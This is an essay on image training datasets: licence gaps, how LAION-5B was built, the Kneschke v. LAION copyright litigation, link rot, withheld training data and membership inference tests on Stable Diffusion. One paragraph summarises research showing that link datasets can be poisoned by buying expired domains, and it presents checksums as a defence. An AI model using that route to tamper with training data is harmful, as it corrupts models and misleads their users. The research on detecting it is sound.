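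The three hosting sites in the audit listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the manual search, about 31% still had none. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' labels were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, often because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. That count includes restricted datasets whose label was blank rather than wrong. By a narrower calculation from their results, 122 of the 432 datasets (28%) that their creators had restricted to non-commercial or academic use had a Hugging Face label that allowed commercial use.

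Longpre and colleagues extended the work to 3,916 text, speech and video datasets but left images for later, so their video results are the closest comparison. Of 104 video datasets, 36% had no documented licence and 32% had a non-commercial licence. But 99% of the video hours came from sources with some non-commercial restriction. A user who reads only the dataset's licence would miss most of those restrictions.

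Lee, Hong and colleagues searched about 48 million CommonPool images with English captions for copyright notices in the caption, in text visible in the picture and in the metadata that cameras and editing programs store with the image. About 1.2 million images, or 2.6%, had a notice, and nearly 90% of those had one in the metadata, where a person looking at the picture would not see it. The findings suggest that roughly 122 million images in the full set have a notice. They also checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 11%.

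These figures are a poor guide to how many images are protected, since copyright does not require a notice. An image with a notice may also be openly licensed, because owners can add notices to Creative Commons photographs. But the figures show that compilers often had access to ownership information and did not pass it on in a usable form.

Medical imaging has the most detailed audit of dataset terms. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) had 30 observers examine 249 competitions with 458 tasks from 2018 to 2023. Only 41% of the tasks had an unambiguous licence. Among the 398 tasks whose terms they could assess, 80% had some inconsistency in licensing or access. That figure includes sites that required registration under a restrictive licence, which may be lawful. The 38% with potentially non-compliant terms is a better measure of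 serious problems. For 20%, different sources gave conflicting licences for the same data, and 16% had no licence the observers could find. Medical data also raises privacy concerns, so these rates may not hold for photographs from the web.

A correctly labelled dataset may still lack the text and notices its licence requires. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets of all types labelled with one of three permissive software licences. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of them. Of the models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. The researchers warn that reuse may fall outside the licence when these are missing. An owner who chose the label would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on it, but the missing notices are a problem for anyone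 who has to credit the original creators.

### When research datasets reach commercial models

Photographers and artists complain that universities and non-profits collect their work for research, and companies then build products on it. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons Biometrics*, traced Creative Commons photographs through a series of datasets, including YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items. Other groups used YFCC100M to build face datasets such as MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces. Open Future's *ai commons report* (2023) describes MegaFace as a set of three million photographs, built by research institutions and companies, that became a standard resource for face recognition. Many people in the pictures had not agreed to this use, and a photographer's copyright licence cannot give consent on their behalf.

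Ghosh and Fossas argue that companies charge for image generators trained on artists' work, while the artists receive nothing and may lose commissions to the generators. They want dataset makers to obtain consent before adding art.

Several lawsuits concern this kind of reuse:

- In 2024 a photographer and three cartoonists sued Google, alleging that it had trained its Imagen generator on their works through LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B.
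- In January 2026 a group of YouTube creators sued Snap over AI features that include an image-editing tool. They allege that it trained on HD-VILA-100M and other video datasets meant only for academic research.
- Earlier suits over Diversity in Faces relied on an Illinois law about biometric data. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois.

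The defendants in these cases are companies that used the datasets, but in Kneschke v. LAION a photographer sued the dataset's publisher and lost. The Hamburg court held that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it released the dataset for free, even though companies could use it too.

When LAION released LAION-5B in 2022, it recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished products with it. It also argued that open data lets people outside large companies study how generative image models work. That is a strong argument for publishing, but LAION's recommendation did not bind users, and commercial use was easy to foresee.

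Stricter licences might not have prevented it. Creative Commons argues that such licences are a poor way to block AI training and can prevent uses the creator would welcome, such as translation. Restrictions also get lost when material is reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the transitions from model to application dropped restrictive terms.

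Publishers can also offer to remove pictures. *VistaHop* lets copyright owners and people in the photographs request removal, and promises to delete the files from its next release if the request is justified. Deletion does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

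## Publishing links to images instead of the images

A link dataset such as LAION-5B contains the web addresses of images instead of copies. The German non-profit LAION publishes LAION-5B, and a lawsuit over how it built the dataset has reached Germany's highest civil court.

EU law treats a link more leniently than a copy. In Svensson (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people may link to a work that its owner has made freely available online, because the link does not bring the work to a new public. In GS Media (2016), the court was stricter about links to unauthorised copies, particularly where whoever posts the link knows that the copy is illegal or wants to make a profit. A list of billions of addresses will include links to some unauthorised copies, but a non-profit that compiles the list with software is unlikely to know which.

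### How LAION built its list

Like CLIP's training set, the 6.6 billion image-text pairs behind a later model called BASIC were not public. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, set out to give other researchers something of similar size. They worked in five steps:

1. **Collect addresses and captions.** Common Crawl, a public web archive, releases a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. LAION's software searched these records for images with alt text, and noted each image's address, its text and the language of the text. It had not yet copied any pictures.

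2. **Download the images.** About 300 small rented computers fetched the files. Each one worked through 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion addresses would take the whole group four to six months.

3. **Remove unusable pairs.** The software dropped captions of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. It also removed duplicates, very large files and files that might be malicious.

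4. **Score how well each caption fits its image.** CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, u, and a caption into another list of the same length, v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

   s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A higher score means a better match. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. These cut-offs removed about 90% of about 50 billion images.

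5. **Publish the table.** Each of the 5.85 billion rows has an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the height and width, and the match score. Two further scores estimate whether the image has a watermark and whether it is sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable.

The harbour photographer's picture would probably have passed LAION's filter if her alt text had been "fishing boats in the harbour at dawn", but probably not if it had been a camera's file name. In the second case, LAION would have copied the file but left its address out of the published list. LAION downloaded about eight and a half images for every one it listed, so most of the photographers whose work it copied would not find that work in the list.

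Schuhmann and colleagues also released their software, and they did the scoring with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had already published. Other researchers can therefore apply the same filter to a new crawl, but they can't check the pictures that LAION rejected, because the table doesn't list them.

### How a user rebuilds the training set

A user first chooses rows from the table, for example those with large images or high match scores. LAION published some selections itself, including 170 million high-resolution images and 120 million that a scoring model rated as attractive. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on such selections and on the English part of the table. The user then runs a program that visits each address and saves the image with its caption, usually after resizing the image.

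*Theia* (2026) describes downloading images from Incidents1M, a collection of pictures of disasters and other incidents. Its publishers released labels and links instead of the images because of copyright and the cost of distributing the files. Some links no longer worked, and some servers blocked automated downloads. Others returned an error page, which a program that didn't check the response would save as an image. The team therefore saved each download to a temporary file and gave it an image file name only after checking that it was complete. To get exactly 100,000 images, they replaced each link that failed permanently with one of the 1.7 million still unused.

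Publishing links works well enough for replication. Schuhmann and colleagues trained CLIP models on 400 million of LAION's image-text pairs, and these models matched or came close to OpenAI's on a range of tests.

Links also leave photographers with some control. If the harbour photographer deletes her picture, people who use the list afterwards can't download it from her site, whereas a copy in an image archive would stay there until the archive's owner removed it. She can also search the list for addresses on her site. Neither affects copies people have already made.

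The websites that host the images pay for all this traffic. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes an image dataset that stores its own files, points out that many of these hosts are public institutions. If costs rise, some may stop putting their collections online, and researchers would lose a source of images.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION over the second step, the download. He had put a photograph online through a picture agency, and in the second half of 2021 LAION downloaded the agency's watermarked preview to check whether the image matched its description. The agency's website banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the court to prohibit LAION from copying his photograph to build AI training datasets.

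The photograph was never in the published dataset, which contains only its address and description. The Federal Court of Justice states this in its summary of the facts, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC reproduced in English in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Kneschke's case is about the copy that LAION made while building the dataset. The courts can decide it without ruling on whether publishing the link was legal or whether Stability AI was allowed to train on the photograph.

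In the first ruling, on 27 September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim, although it agreed with Kneschke that LAION had copied the photograph. LAION argued that the general exception for temporary copies applied because its software deleted the files automatically. The court disagreed, because that exception covers brief copies that arise as part of a technical process, and LAION had deliberately fetched the files to analyse them.

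LAION won because of the research exception in section 60d of the German Copyright Act. Kneschke had argued that compiling a database does not in itself produce scientific knowledge. Bird & Bird's *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the court rejected this argument because it considered research to include preparatory work aimed at later discoveries, such as building a dataset on which others can train models. The court also regarded LAION's purpose as non-commercial.

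The court did not need to decide whether LAION could also rely on section 44b, the German version of the EU's Article 4 exception, which lets rights holders opt out. But it suggested that the agency's terms might be a valid opt-out.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Unlike the lower court, it held that both exceptions protected LAION, according to its press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

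The appeal judges regarded creating the dataset as applied research because it was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge later. Kneschke also argued that LAION was too close to commercial AI companies to qualify. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* lists the links the court considered: companies had provided computing power, one had paid $5,000 for access to data, and some LAION members worked for firms such as Google and Stability AI. The court found no proof that any company had decisive influence over LAION.

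German law recognises an opt-out for online works only if it is machine-readable. The court accepted that the agency's terms counted as Kneschke's own opt-out, but they were written in ordinary language. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) explains that the court treated terms as machine-readable only if a program could interpret them automatically, not just capture their text.

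Kneschke replied that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of use. The judges considered this irrelevant, because such tools were not in wide use when LAION downloaded the photograph. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised this too late in the proceedings. According to heise online's *AI Training*, LAION's software could compare a picture with a caption, but the judges did not accept that this showed the software could evaluate long terms of use.

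The court's reasoning is persuasive for 2021 but may not help anyone who compiles a link dataset now. Bird & Bird note that the test depends on the technology available at the time of the download, so a plain sentence in a website's terms might count as a valid opt-out today. A company that builds a new dataset should therefore treat such sentences as possible opt-outs. A research organisation can still rely on section 60d, which has no opt-out.

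The appeal court also found that making a dataset for analysis did not compete with the sale or licensing of Kneschke's photograph, and that competition from future AI models was too abstract a risk to change the result. Photographers can reasonably object that this competition was foreseeable, since LAION built the dataset so that people could train models on it, though the objection seems better directed at the people who train and sell those models. The court also found that Kneschke was not entitled to payment, because the legislature had chosen not to require any for uses under the exception.

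Accounts differ on what the ruling means for training. Bird & Bird write that the court extended the mining exception to the training of generative models. But according to the Federal Court of Justice's summary, the appeal court said that comparing the picture with its description already counted as mining, so it did not matter whether later training did too. On the second account, the ruling protects people who compile link datasets but gives much less support to those who train on the images.

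Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that it concerned only the creation of the dataset and not any later training, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it.

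Kneschke's lawyer argued that this was not data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example, since each comparison produced information about whether the two matched. The wording of the law supports LAION, because Section 44b defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works, so a single picture can be enough.

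The judges may not settle the matter themselves. Both exceptions come from an EU directive, and Koch said the court must refer any open questions about it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German court as "poised" to refer questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research. A referral could be especially important if the EU judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the questions about training in Like Company's case against Google.

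The German court said at the hearing that it would announce the date of its decision later. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives the date as 17 December 2026. The date is provisional because Zeitgeistish is a small news site and the court has not publicly confirmed its report. The court could also refer the case to the EU court instead of giving a final judgment.

If Kneschke wins, LAION would be barred from copying his photograph again to build a dataset. He did not ask the court to make LAION remove the photograph's address from its published list, so the list could probably stay online. Compiling a new list in Germany would become much harder, because nobody can check whether a caption fits a picture without downloading the picture.

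### How many of the links still work

Link rot is the gradual failure of links as people move, change or delete what they put online. The measurements below count different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What researchers tried to retrieve | When | Share still available |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the English part of LAION-5B (Gokaslan and colleagues) | 2023 | About 1.1 billion of roughly 2 billion, or 55% |
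| Web pages that existed in 2013 (Pew Research, cited in *Public Domain 12M*) | A decade later | About 62% |
| Web pages in a German academic collection (*RefinedGAW* (2026)) | 3 August 2026 | 36% |
| PDF files in the same collection | 3 August 2026 | 40% |

The figure for LAION is the most relevant. LAION had downloaded every listed image in 2021 or shortly afterwards. About two years later, Gokaslan and colleagues could download only a little over half of them for CommonCanvas. Pew found a smaller loss among web pages, even over ten years. One possible reason for the difference is that a site can keep a page at the same address for years while replacing its images. Another is that a program requesting millions of files meets obstacles that a person with a browser does not.

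*RefinedGAW* publishes an index of documents from German academic websites and leaves users to fetch many of the texts from the original addresses. To test how well this works, its developers tried to download random samples of the documents. Their program obeyed the sites' rules for automated visitors and limited its speed, retries and file sizes, so some of the documents it failed to retrieve may still be online.

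Websites can also start to restrict automated downloads. *Public Domain 12M* cites a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative that up to 45% of the previously accessible content in major datasets came under restrictions between August 2023 and January 2024. A group that respects the new restrictions will rebuild a smaller dataset than one that downloaded earlier or ignores the restrictions, even if every link still works.

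A group may also end up with fewer images because of its own choices. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) therefore gives separate figures, for a large crawl of the DataComp link dataset, for the share of attempted addresses that returned a file and the share that also passed the team's checks for readable files and sufficient quality. Most images that failed the checks were below the team's minimum of 256 pixels on the shorter side. These images are still online, and another group with a lower limit could use them.

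A reader could easily mistake unfinished work in the same crawl for link rot. At the time of one progress report, the program had tried about 372 million of 941 million addresses, or 39.5%. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the remaining addresses still worked.

The effect on research also depends on which images disappear. If the losses were random, the remaining images would be a smaller but similar sample, and a group with enough of them could still replicate most results. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) tested this on CommonPool by comparing 1,000 images that downloaded successfully with 1,000 that didn't, using information recorded before the links failed. On average, the missing images were larger, showed more faces and matched their captions better. The differences were slight, so the losses may matter little for models trained on very broad collections. But comparing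 averages on 1,000 images could easily miss the loss of a small subject area. If most pictures of one regional craft came from a single website that closed, a model trained afterwards might learn little about that craft, even though the averages had barely changed.

The study also looked for 1,000 failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found records for 21.3% of them. Even if every record included a usable image, the archive could replace only about a fifth of the missing ones.

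### Two groups that download the same list

Suppose a laboratory publishes a list of 100 million image addresses in 2022. One group downloads the images immediately and trains a model. A second group reads the paper about that model in 2026 and wants to rerun the experiment with the same code, but some of the images are no longer available. The figures are invented, but the losses are in line with those for LAION.

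The first group retrieves only 92 million images because some sites are already unavailable. The second retrieves 55 million. Of these, 54 million are at addresses that also worked for the first group, and the other million are on servers that were temporarily down in 2022. At 2 million of the shared addresses, the owner has since replaced the picture.

The two groups therefore have 52 million images in common, which is 95% of the second group's set but only 57% of the first group's. The harbour photograph is in the first set but not the second, because the photographer redesigned her website in 2024 and the old address stopped working.

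If the second group's model produces worse pictures, the cause may be the difference in data rather than a mistake in the original paper. *Public Domain 12M* warns that even small changes in training data can considerably affect a model's performance, and here the two sets differ by tens of millions of images.

The second group could add 37 million images from other sources to reach 92 million. *Theia*'s program did something similar on a smaller scale when it replaced failed downloads with other images from the same list. The two sets would then be the same size, but they would still share only 52 million images. A paper that gave only the name of the list and the number of images would make them look identical.

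A fairer test would be for both groups to train on the 52 million images they have in common. The first group can do this only if it has kept its files, which the EU research exception allows for verification. It would also have to pay for a second training run. If the two models then performed equally well, the groups could conclude that the code works as described and that the missing images explain the gap. They still wouldn't have reproduced the original result, because only the first group can train on all 92 million.

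Later groups will probably retrieve even fewer of the original images, so a link dataset is most useful to people who download it soon after publication. A laboratory can publish the identifiers of the images it retrieved, along with the retrieval date, so that later readers can tell which images they are missing.

### When the picture behind a link changes

In the example, 2 million addresses still worked but returned a different picture. This is harder to notice than a broken link, because the download succeeds and the program pairs the new picture with the old caption. The cause is usually harmless, such as a shop reusing the address of last year's jacket photo for this year's, or a website showing a "picture not available" image in place of a deleted photograph.

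Someone could also change the linked content on purpose. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that some addresses in popular link datasets were on websites whose domain names had expired. Anyone who took over these names could decide what later users of the list would download. The researchers estimated that a person could gain control of a modest fraction of a dataset this way, but found that nobody was exploiting the weakness at the time. The publisher of a list can't prevent this by checking the images before publication, because the change happens afterwards.

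Users can detect such a change with a published checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. With a good method, any change to the file will in practice produce a different code. The publisher calculates the checksum while it has the image and adds it to the table. Users repeat the calculation on their downloads and discard files whose codes differ. LAION downloaded every image on its list and could have recorded checksums, but Schuhmann and colleagues do not include any among the published columns.

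Checksums can't restore the original picture, and they also reject harmless changes. If a website recompresses its photographs to save space, every checksum will fail, even though a visitor may see no difference. In the *RefinedGAW* test, a strict check would have rejected 44% of the PDF files that could still be downloaded, because they were not identical to the archived versions. A user with few images to spare may prefer to keep the changed files and check a sample by eye, accepting some risk of deliberate tampering.

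Even an identical file can yield different training data. In that test, about 23% of all the PDF records led to an unchanged file, but the software recovered the exact archived text for only 8% of all the records. Images also need processing, and two programs can resize the same photograph to slightly different pixels. A publisher who wants others to repeat the work closely should therefore specify the processing software and its version.

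### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline that month over this report, not over copyright.

Schuhmann and colleagues had tried to filter out illegal content when they built the list, but warned that automated filters were far from perfect. They also said publishing the list would give outsiders a chance to examine a dataset of this size. The Stanford researchers could examine it because the list was public.

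In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared its list with records from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 links. That is about one in every 2.6 million, too few to noticeably change what a model learns about ordinary subjects. The new list has about 5.5 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion.

For about eight months, researchers had no official copy of the dataset behind many published models, and the version they can get now is different. Nobody should circulate the original list, because it would lead people to illegal images. Those who still have it can compare it with the new version and delete the rows that LAION removed. They also need to deal with any images they downloaded from those addresses, because deleting a row leaves the downloaded file on disk.

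## What cannot be checked when training images are withheld

Nobody outside Midjourney can search its training set the way the Stanford researchers searched LAION-5B, because the company has released neither the images nor their URLs. Outsiders can study the images the model produces, but those don't reliably show which images it was trained on.

### Six questions that need the images

Exact reproduction is the most obvious loss, because it needs the same pictures as well as the same code.

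Readers also can't tell how much of an improvement came from a new method rather than the data. *Rethinking Layered Graphic Design Generation with a Top-Down Approach* (2025) describes a system that produces designs in separately editable layers. Its developers trained it on 39,233 designs from an in-house dataset and compared the results with those of Ideogram 2.0, a commercial generator. Another group could try the method on different designs, but it couldn't train a rival method on the same ones. Substitutes are scarce because clean layers are usually found in proprietary design files, as *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) points out.

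Test images can leak into the training set. Developers often test an image model by giving it captions from a standard collection such as COCO and comparing its output with the original photographs. If the model was trained on those photographs, it may score well partly because it memorized them. Finding such leaks requires comparing the test images with the training images themselves, because the same photograph can appear on several sites under different captions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 AI companies it assessed adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlap.

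When training images are withheld, a photographer cannot look up whether her own picture was among them. She has to rely on a statistical test of the model, and such tests are still weak.

Tracing an output to its sources is even harder. Attribution methods score each training image by how much it seems to have contributed to a generated picture, but they can rank only the images the researcher supplies. If the true source is missing, another image will rank first and may look convincing. Researchers therefore develop these methods on collections they can download. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, COCO and ArtBench-10, a collection of artworks. It lists ArtBench-10 as having a "Fair Use license", although fair use is not a licence.

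Even a simple search of an open training set can be informative. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by a CommonCanvas model, which Gokaslan and colleagues had trained only on Creative Commons photographs. The paper states that the training set contains no copyrighted imagery of such characters, but it also prints training images that it labels as Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. People probably photographed costumes and toys and released the photographs under an open licence, which doesn't license the character. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the training images are public.

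Captions alone allow a weaker kind of tracing. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for words that make a model draw a famous character without naming it. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They ranked candidate words by how often each appeared alongside the character's name in several text collections, and the words from LAION's captions worked best in most comparisons. They attribute this to image models training more often on LAION than on the text-only collections. That explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't identify any picture that a particular model learned from.

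Bias audits need the images because captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Suppose a model asked for a doctor draws a man 90% of the time. If men appear in 90% of its training pictures of doctors, the model has copied an imbalance, and the developer could add pictures of female doctors. If men appear in 70%, the model has exaggerated the imbalance, and the developer should also look at the training method. Few captions say whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so someone has to look at the pictures or run a classifier on them. *No Safe Dose* (2026) did this kind of work for unsafe content, labelling widely used image datasets at large scale and training models to study how such content affects the output.

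### The reasons authors give

Recent papers on image generation give several different reasons for not passing images on:

- In June 2025, *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images, gave privacy as the reason for sharing generated pictures in place of sensitive training data.
- In January 2026, *Improving Flexible Image Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) answered "No" to a standard conference question about open access to data and code. On the data, it explained that readers can get ImageNet from its official source under its licence.
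- In March 2026, *Inference-time Trajectory Optimization for Structure-Preserving Manga Image Editing* (2026) set out a copyright rule for choosing data. Its researchers used Manga109s, a collection of Japanese comics, because the artists had formally permitted research use. They rejected a larger collection whose documentation didn't establish where the rights stood, and another that nobody could fully rebuild because some of its links had failed.
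- In May 2026, the *No Safe Dose* team cited safety. It released its models, labels and generated images, but only for research and only to people who apply for access.
- In June 2026, Hill withheld the altered photographs that went into the six commercial models. The software that alters them is proprietary to Stelais, and the pictures would have been worked examples of what it does. These are study images rather than training images, but the reason is commercial secrecy.
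- In July 2026, *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion* (2026) sent readers to the original providers of its test images, citing licences and access conditions.

A licence statement doesn't always mean that the licence forbids sharing. In the last case, one of the collections, PIE-Bench++, is under CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone share copies. The team may have been cautious, or may have seen no point in duplicating files that others already host.

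There seems to be no published count of how often each reason applies. The six papers above illustrate the range of reasons but are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common each one is. The reasons also overlap, since a portrait may raise both copyright and privacy problems. How hard it is for readers to get the images varies widely. They can apply for access to ImageNet, but they usually have no way to obtain a company's in-house collection.

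Companies' motives are harder to establish, because a company that says nothing about its data doesn't have to explain why. Wan and colleagues think current copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing what they trained on. But they also found very large differences between companies that face similar conditions, and concluded that much depends on each company's choice.

### What companies disclose about their data

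Wan and colleagues' index is the most systematic evidence on this. The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company publishes a particular piece of information. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team wrote reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to search for anything it had missed. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

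Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its data, such as which public datasets it uses and whom it pays for licences. Companies averaged 31% on these. Five more cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight scored zero. Only IBM scored 100% on both groups.

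Midjourney was the only company the team assessed on an image generator. It scored 0% on both groups and 14 out of 100 overall, tied with xAI for the lowest total. Stability AI didn't reply, and Adobe declined to take part. Google and OpenAI also make image generators, but the team assessed them on models that produce text. The index therefore shows that one important image company discloses almost nothing about its data, but it can't give an industry average.

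The mean total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

Suppose the harbour photographer suspects that a company trained on her picture and the company won't say. Someone with the model's weights could run a membership test, which security researchers call a membership inference attack. The simplest version uses the same error that training reduces. Software adds random noise ε to the picture, and the model f estimates that noise from the noisy picture x_t at noise level t:

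L = |ε − f(x_t, t)|²

The test classifies a picture as a training image if its error L is below a chosen threshold, since training should lower the error for pictures in the training set. But a model can easily remove the noise from a photograph of clear sky whether or not it was trained on that photograph, so a low error for one picture is weak evidence by itself that the picture was in the training set.

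To measure how well a test identifies training images, the tester needs some pictures that were definitely in the training set, to see how many the test catches, and some that definitely weren't, to see how often it wrongly flags them. The two groups also have to be alike. If the training pictures are professional photographs and the others are phone snapshots, a test could score well by telling the two styles apart, without detecting whether a picture was used in training.

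Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, built such a test for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. Finding members was easy, because the model had trained on a known selection of about 600 million LAION images. Finding non-members was difficult, because nobody had set any images aside for testing. The researchers worked in three steps:

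1. **Find candidates.** They took about 160,000 images from the part of LAION-5B whose captions were not in English, using a version in which LAION had machine-translated the captions.

2. **Remove duplicates.** A picture with a German caption may also be in the English part with a different caption. For each candidate, the researchers retrieved up to 40 of the most similar images in LAION-5B and rejected the candidate if an English-language match was too close. This removed about 75% of the candidates and left 42,500. The cut-off was deliberately cautious: just below it, only 8 of 100 candidates were real duplicates. The researchers then checked 300 of the remaining images by eye and found no duplicates.

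3. **Match the two groups.** Translated captions read differently from original ones, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with 90% accuracy. The researchers trained classifiers to do this and kept only the members that the classifiers mistook for non-members. After three rounds, the accuracy was close to chance, and they had about 40,000 members.

The match was good but not perfect. The researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how much the two groups' captions differed statistically. It fell from 66.4 to 13.5, compared with about 10 for two random halves of the same group.

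They then ran several membership tests on the unchanged model. For comparison, they ran the same tests in the kind of setup they were criticising, where they trained the model further on 633 Pokémon pictures and used 200 others from the same collection as non-members. The table shows the share of training images that each test identified when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the non-members.

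| What the tester has, and the test | Unchanged Stable Diffusion | Model trained further on Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, simple error test | 1.92% | 80.9% |
| Full weights, best test on the unchanged model | 2.51% | 97.3% |
| Full weights, best test on the Pokémon model | 2.42% | 99.5% |
| Only the parts that encode text and images | 0.93% | 7.15% |
| Only prompts and the resulting pictures | 0.35% | 12.0% |

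Tests for whether an image was in the training data look almost perfect on the Pokémon model because it was trained so many times on a small, uniform set of pictures that it overfitted to them. On the unchanged model, the best test correctly flagged about 25 of every 1,000 training images and wrongly flagged 10 of every 1,000 others. Random guessing with the same error rate would correctly flag 10 of every 1,000 training images. If a tester checked equal numbers of both kinds of image, more than a quarter of the flagged images would not be from the training data, so a photographer couldn't prove much with this test. Someone who could only send prompts to the model, as with most commercial services, would do no better than guessing.

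A stronger test of whether a picture was in the training set is to train many copies of the model on random subsets of that set, then compare how copies trained with and without the picture behave. This test needs the training images too. Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000, so thirty copies would cost $18 million.

The researchers could run this evaluation only because they knew what Stable Diffusion had trained on and could search it for duplicates. If a model's training set is secret, a tester has no images confirmed to be in it and can't rule out that the images assumed to be outside it were in fact included. The test is therefore hardest to trust when the training set is withheld, which is also when people most need it, since anyone who has the set can look the picture up instead.

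Later work has changed what the tests look for, but it still relies on open data. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) tests whether a model was trained on a subject, such as a face, a building or a painting, using three to six images of the subject instead of a single picture. To decide which subjects a model had been trained on, the researchers searched the known training datasets and prompted the model for each subject.

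*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) concentrates on memorised pictures, which are a small share of a typical training set. The "null" in its title is the statistical term for the case where there is nothing to find, here a version of the non-member problem. For Stable Diffusion, the study uses memorised images that an earlier team had found by reverse image search, with material from LAION as the control. It also trains small models on recorded subsets of CIFAR-10, so it is certain which images each model was trained on. This makes the statistics more rigorous, but a photographer whose picture was used in training without being memorised would still need a different test.

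### Protected images in the papers themselves

Copyright also affects the examples that researchers can show. He and colleagues tested whether models would draw 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, so their evidence consists largely of pictures of characters such as Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They argue in their ethics statement that many countries would allow the pictures in the paper as part of research, for example under US fair use. Outside the paper, they say they may share certain images only with researchers who request them and agree to use them properly. They released their prompts and descriptions more freely, because most are too generic for copyright to protect.

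GPT-4V, an AI model that can interpret images, decided whether each picture showed the intended character. In a check of 200 pictures, it agreed with the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time. A reader who doubts some of its other decisions would want to see those pictures. Readers can generate similar pictures from the open models using the published prompts and settings, but they can do this with DALL·E 3, which runs on OpenAI's servers, only while the company keeps the same version available.

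Other researchers publish reduced versions. *The Null Is the Hard Part* redistributes no LAION images and releases its Stable Diffusion pictures at 32 pixels. At that size, a square picture has 1,024 pixels, compared with 262,144 at 512 by 512. A reader can compare the rough layout with the original but can't judge whether a portrait is a good likeness. The paper also provides its measurements and the scripts to regenerate the pictures, so a reader with enough computing power can recover the detail.

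Research on existing pictures has a similar problem. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an AI model to label comic pages, and promises to release the labels but not the pages. On one task, a second model judged 45 of the same pages, and the two models agreed only moderately (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Readers who want to settle the disagreements have to get the pages from whoever holds the original collection.

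Published examples can also be removed later. The 2025 study of infringement detection lets creators ask for their pictures to be removed from its dataset, and the researchers promise to delete the files after confirming ownership. This is fair to the creators, but later users may get a smaller dataset.

### Are open weights and a similar dataset enough?

A developer could object that researchers rarely need the original images, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and a good method should also work on a comparable dataset.

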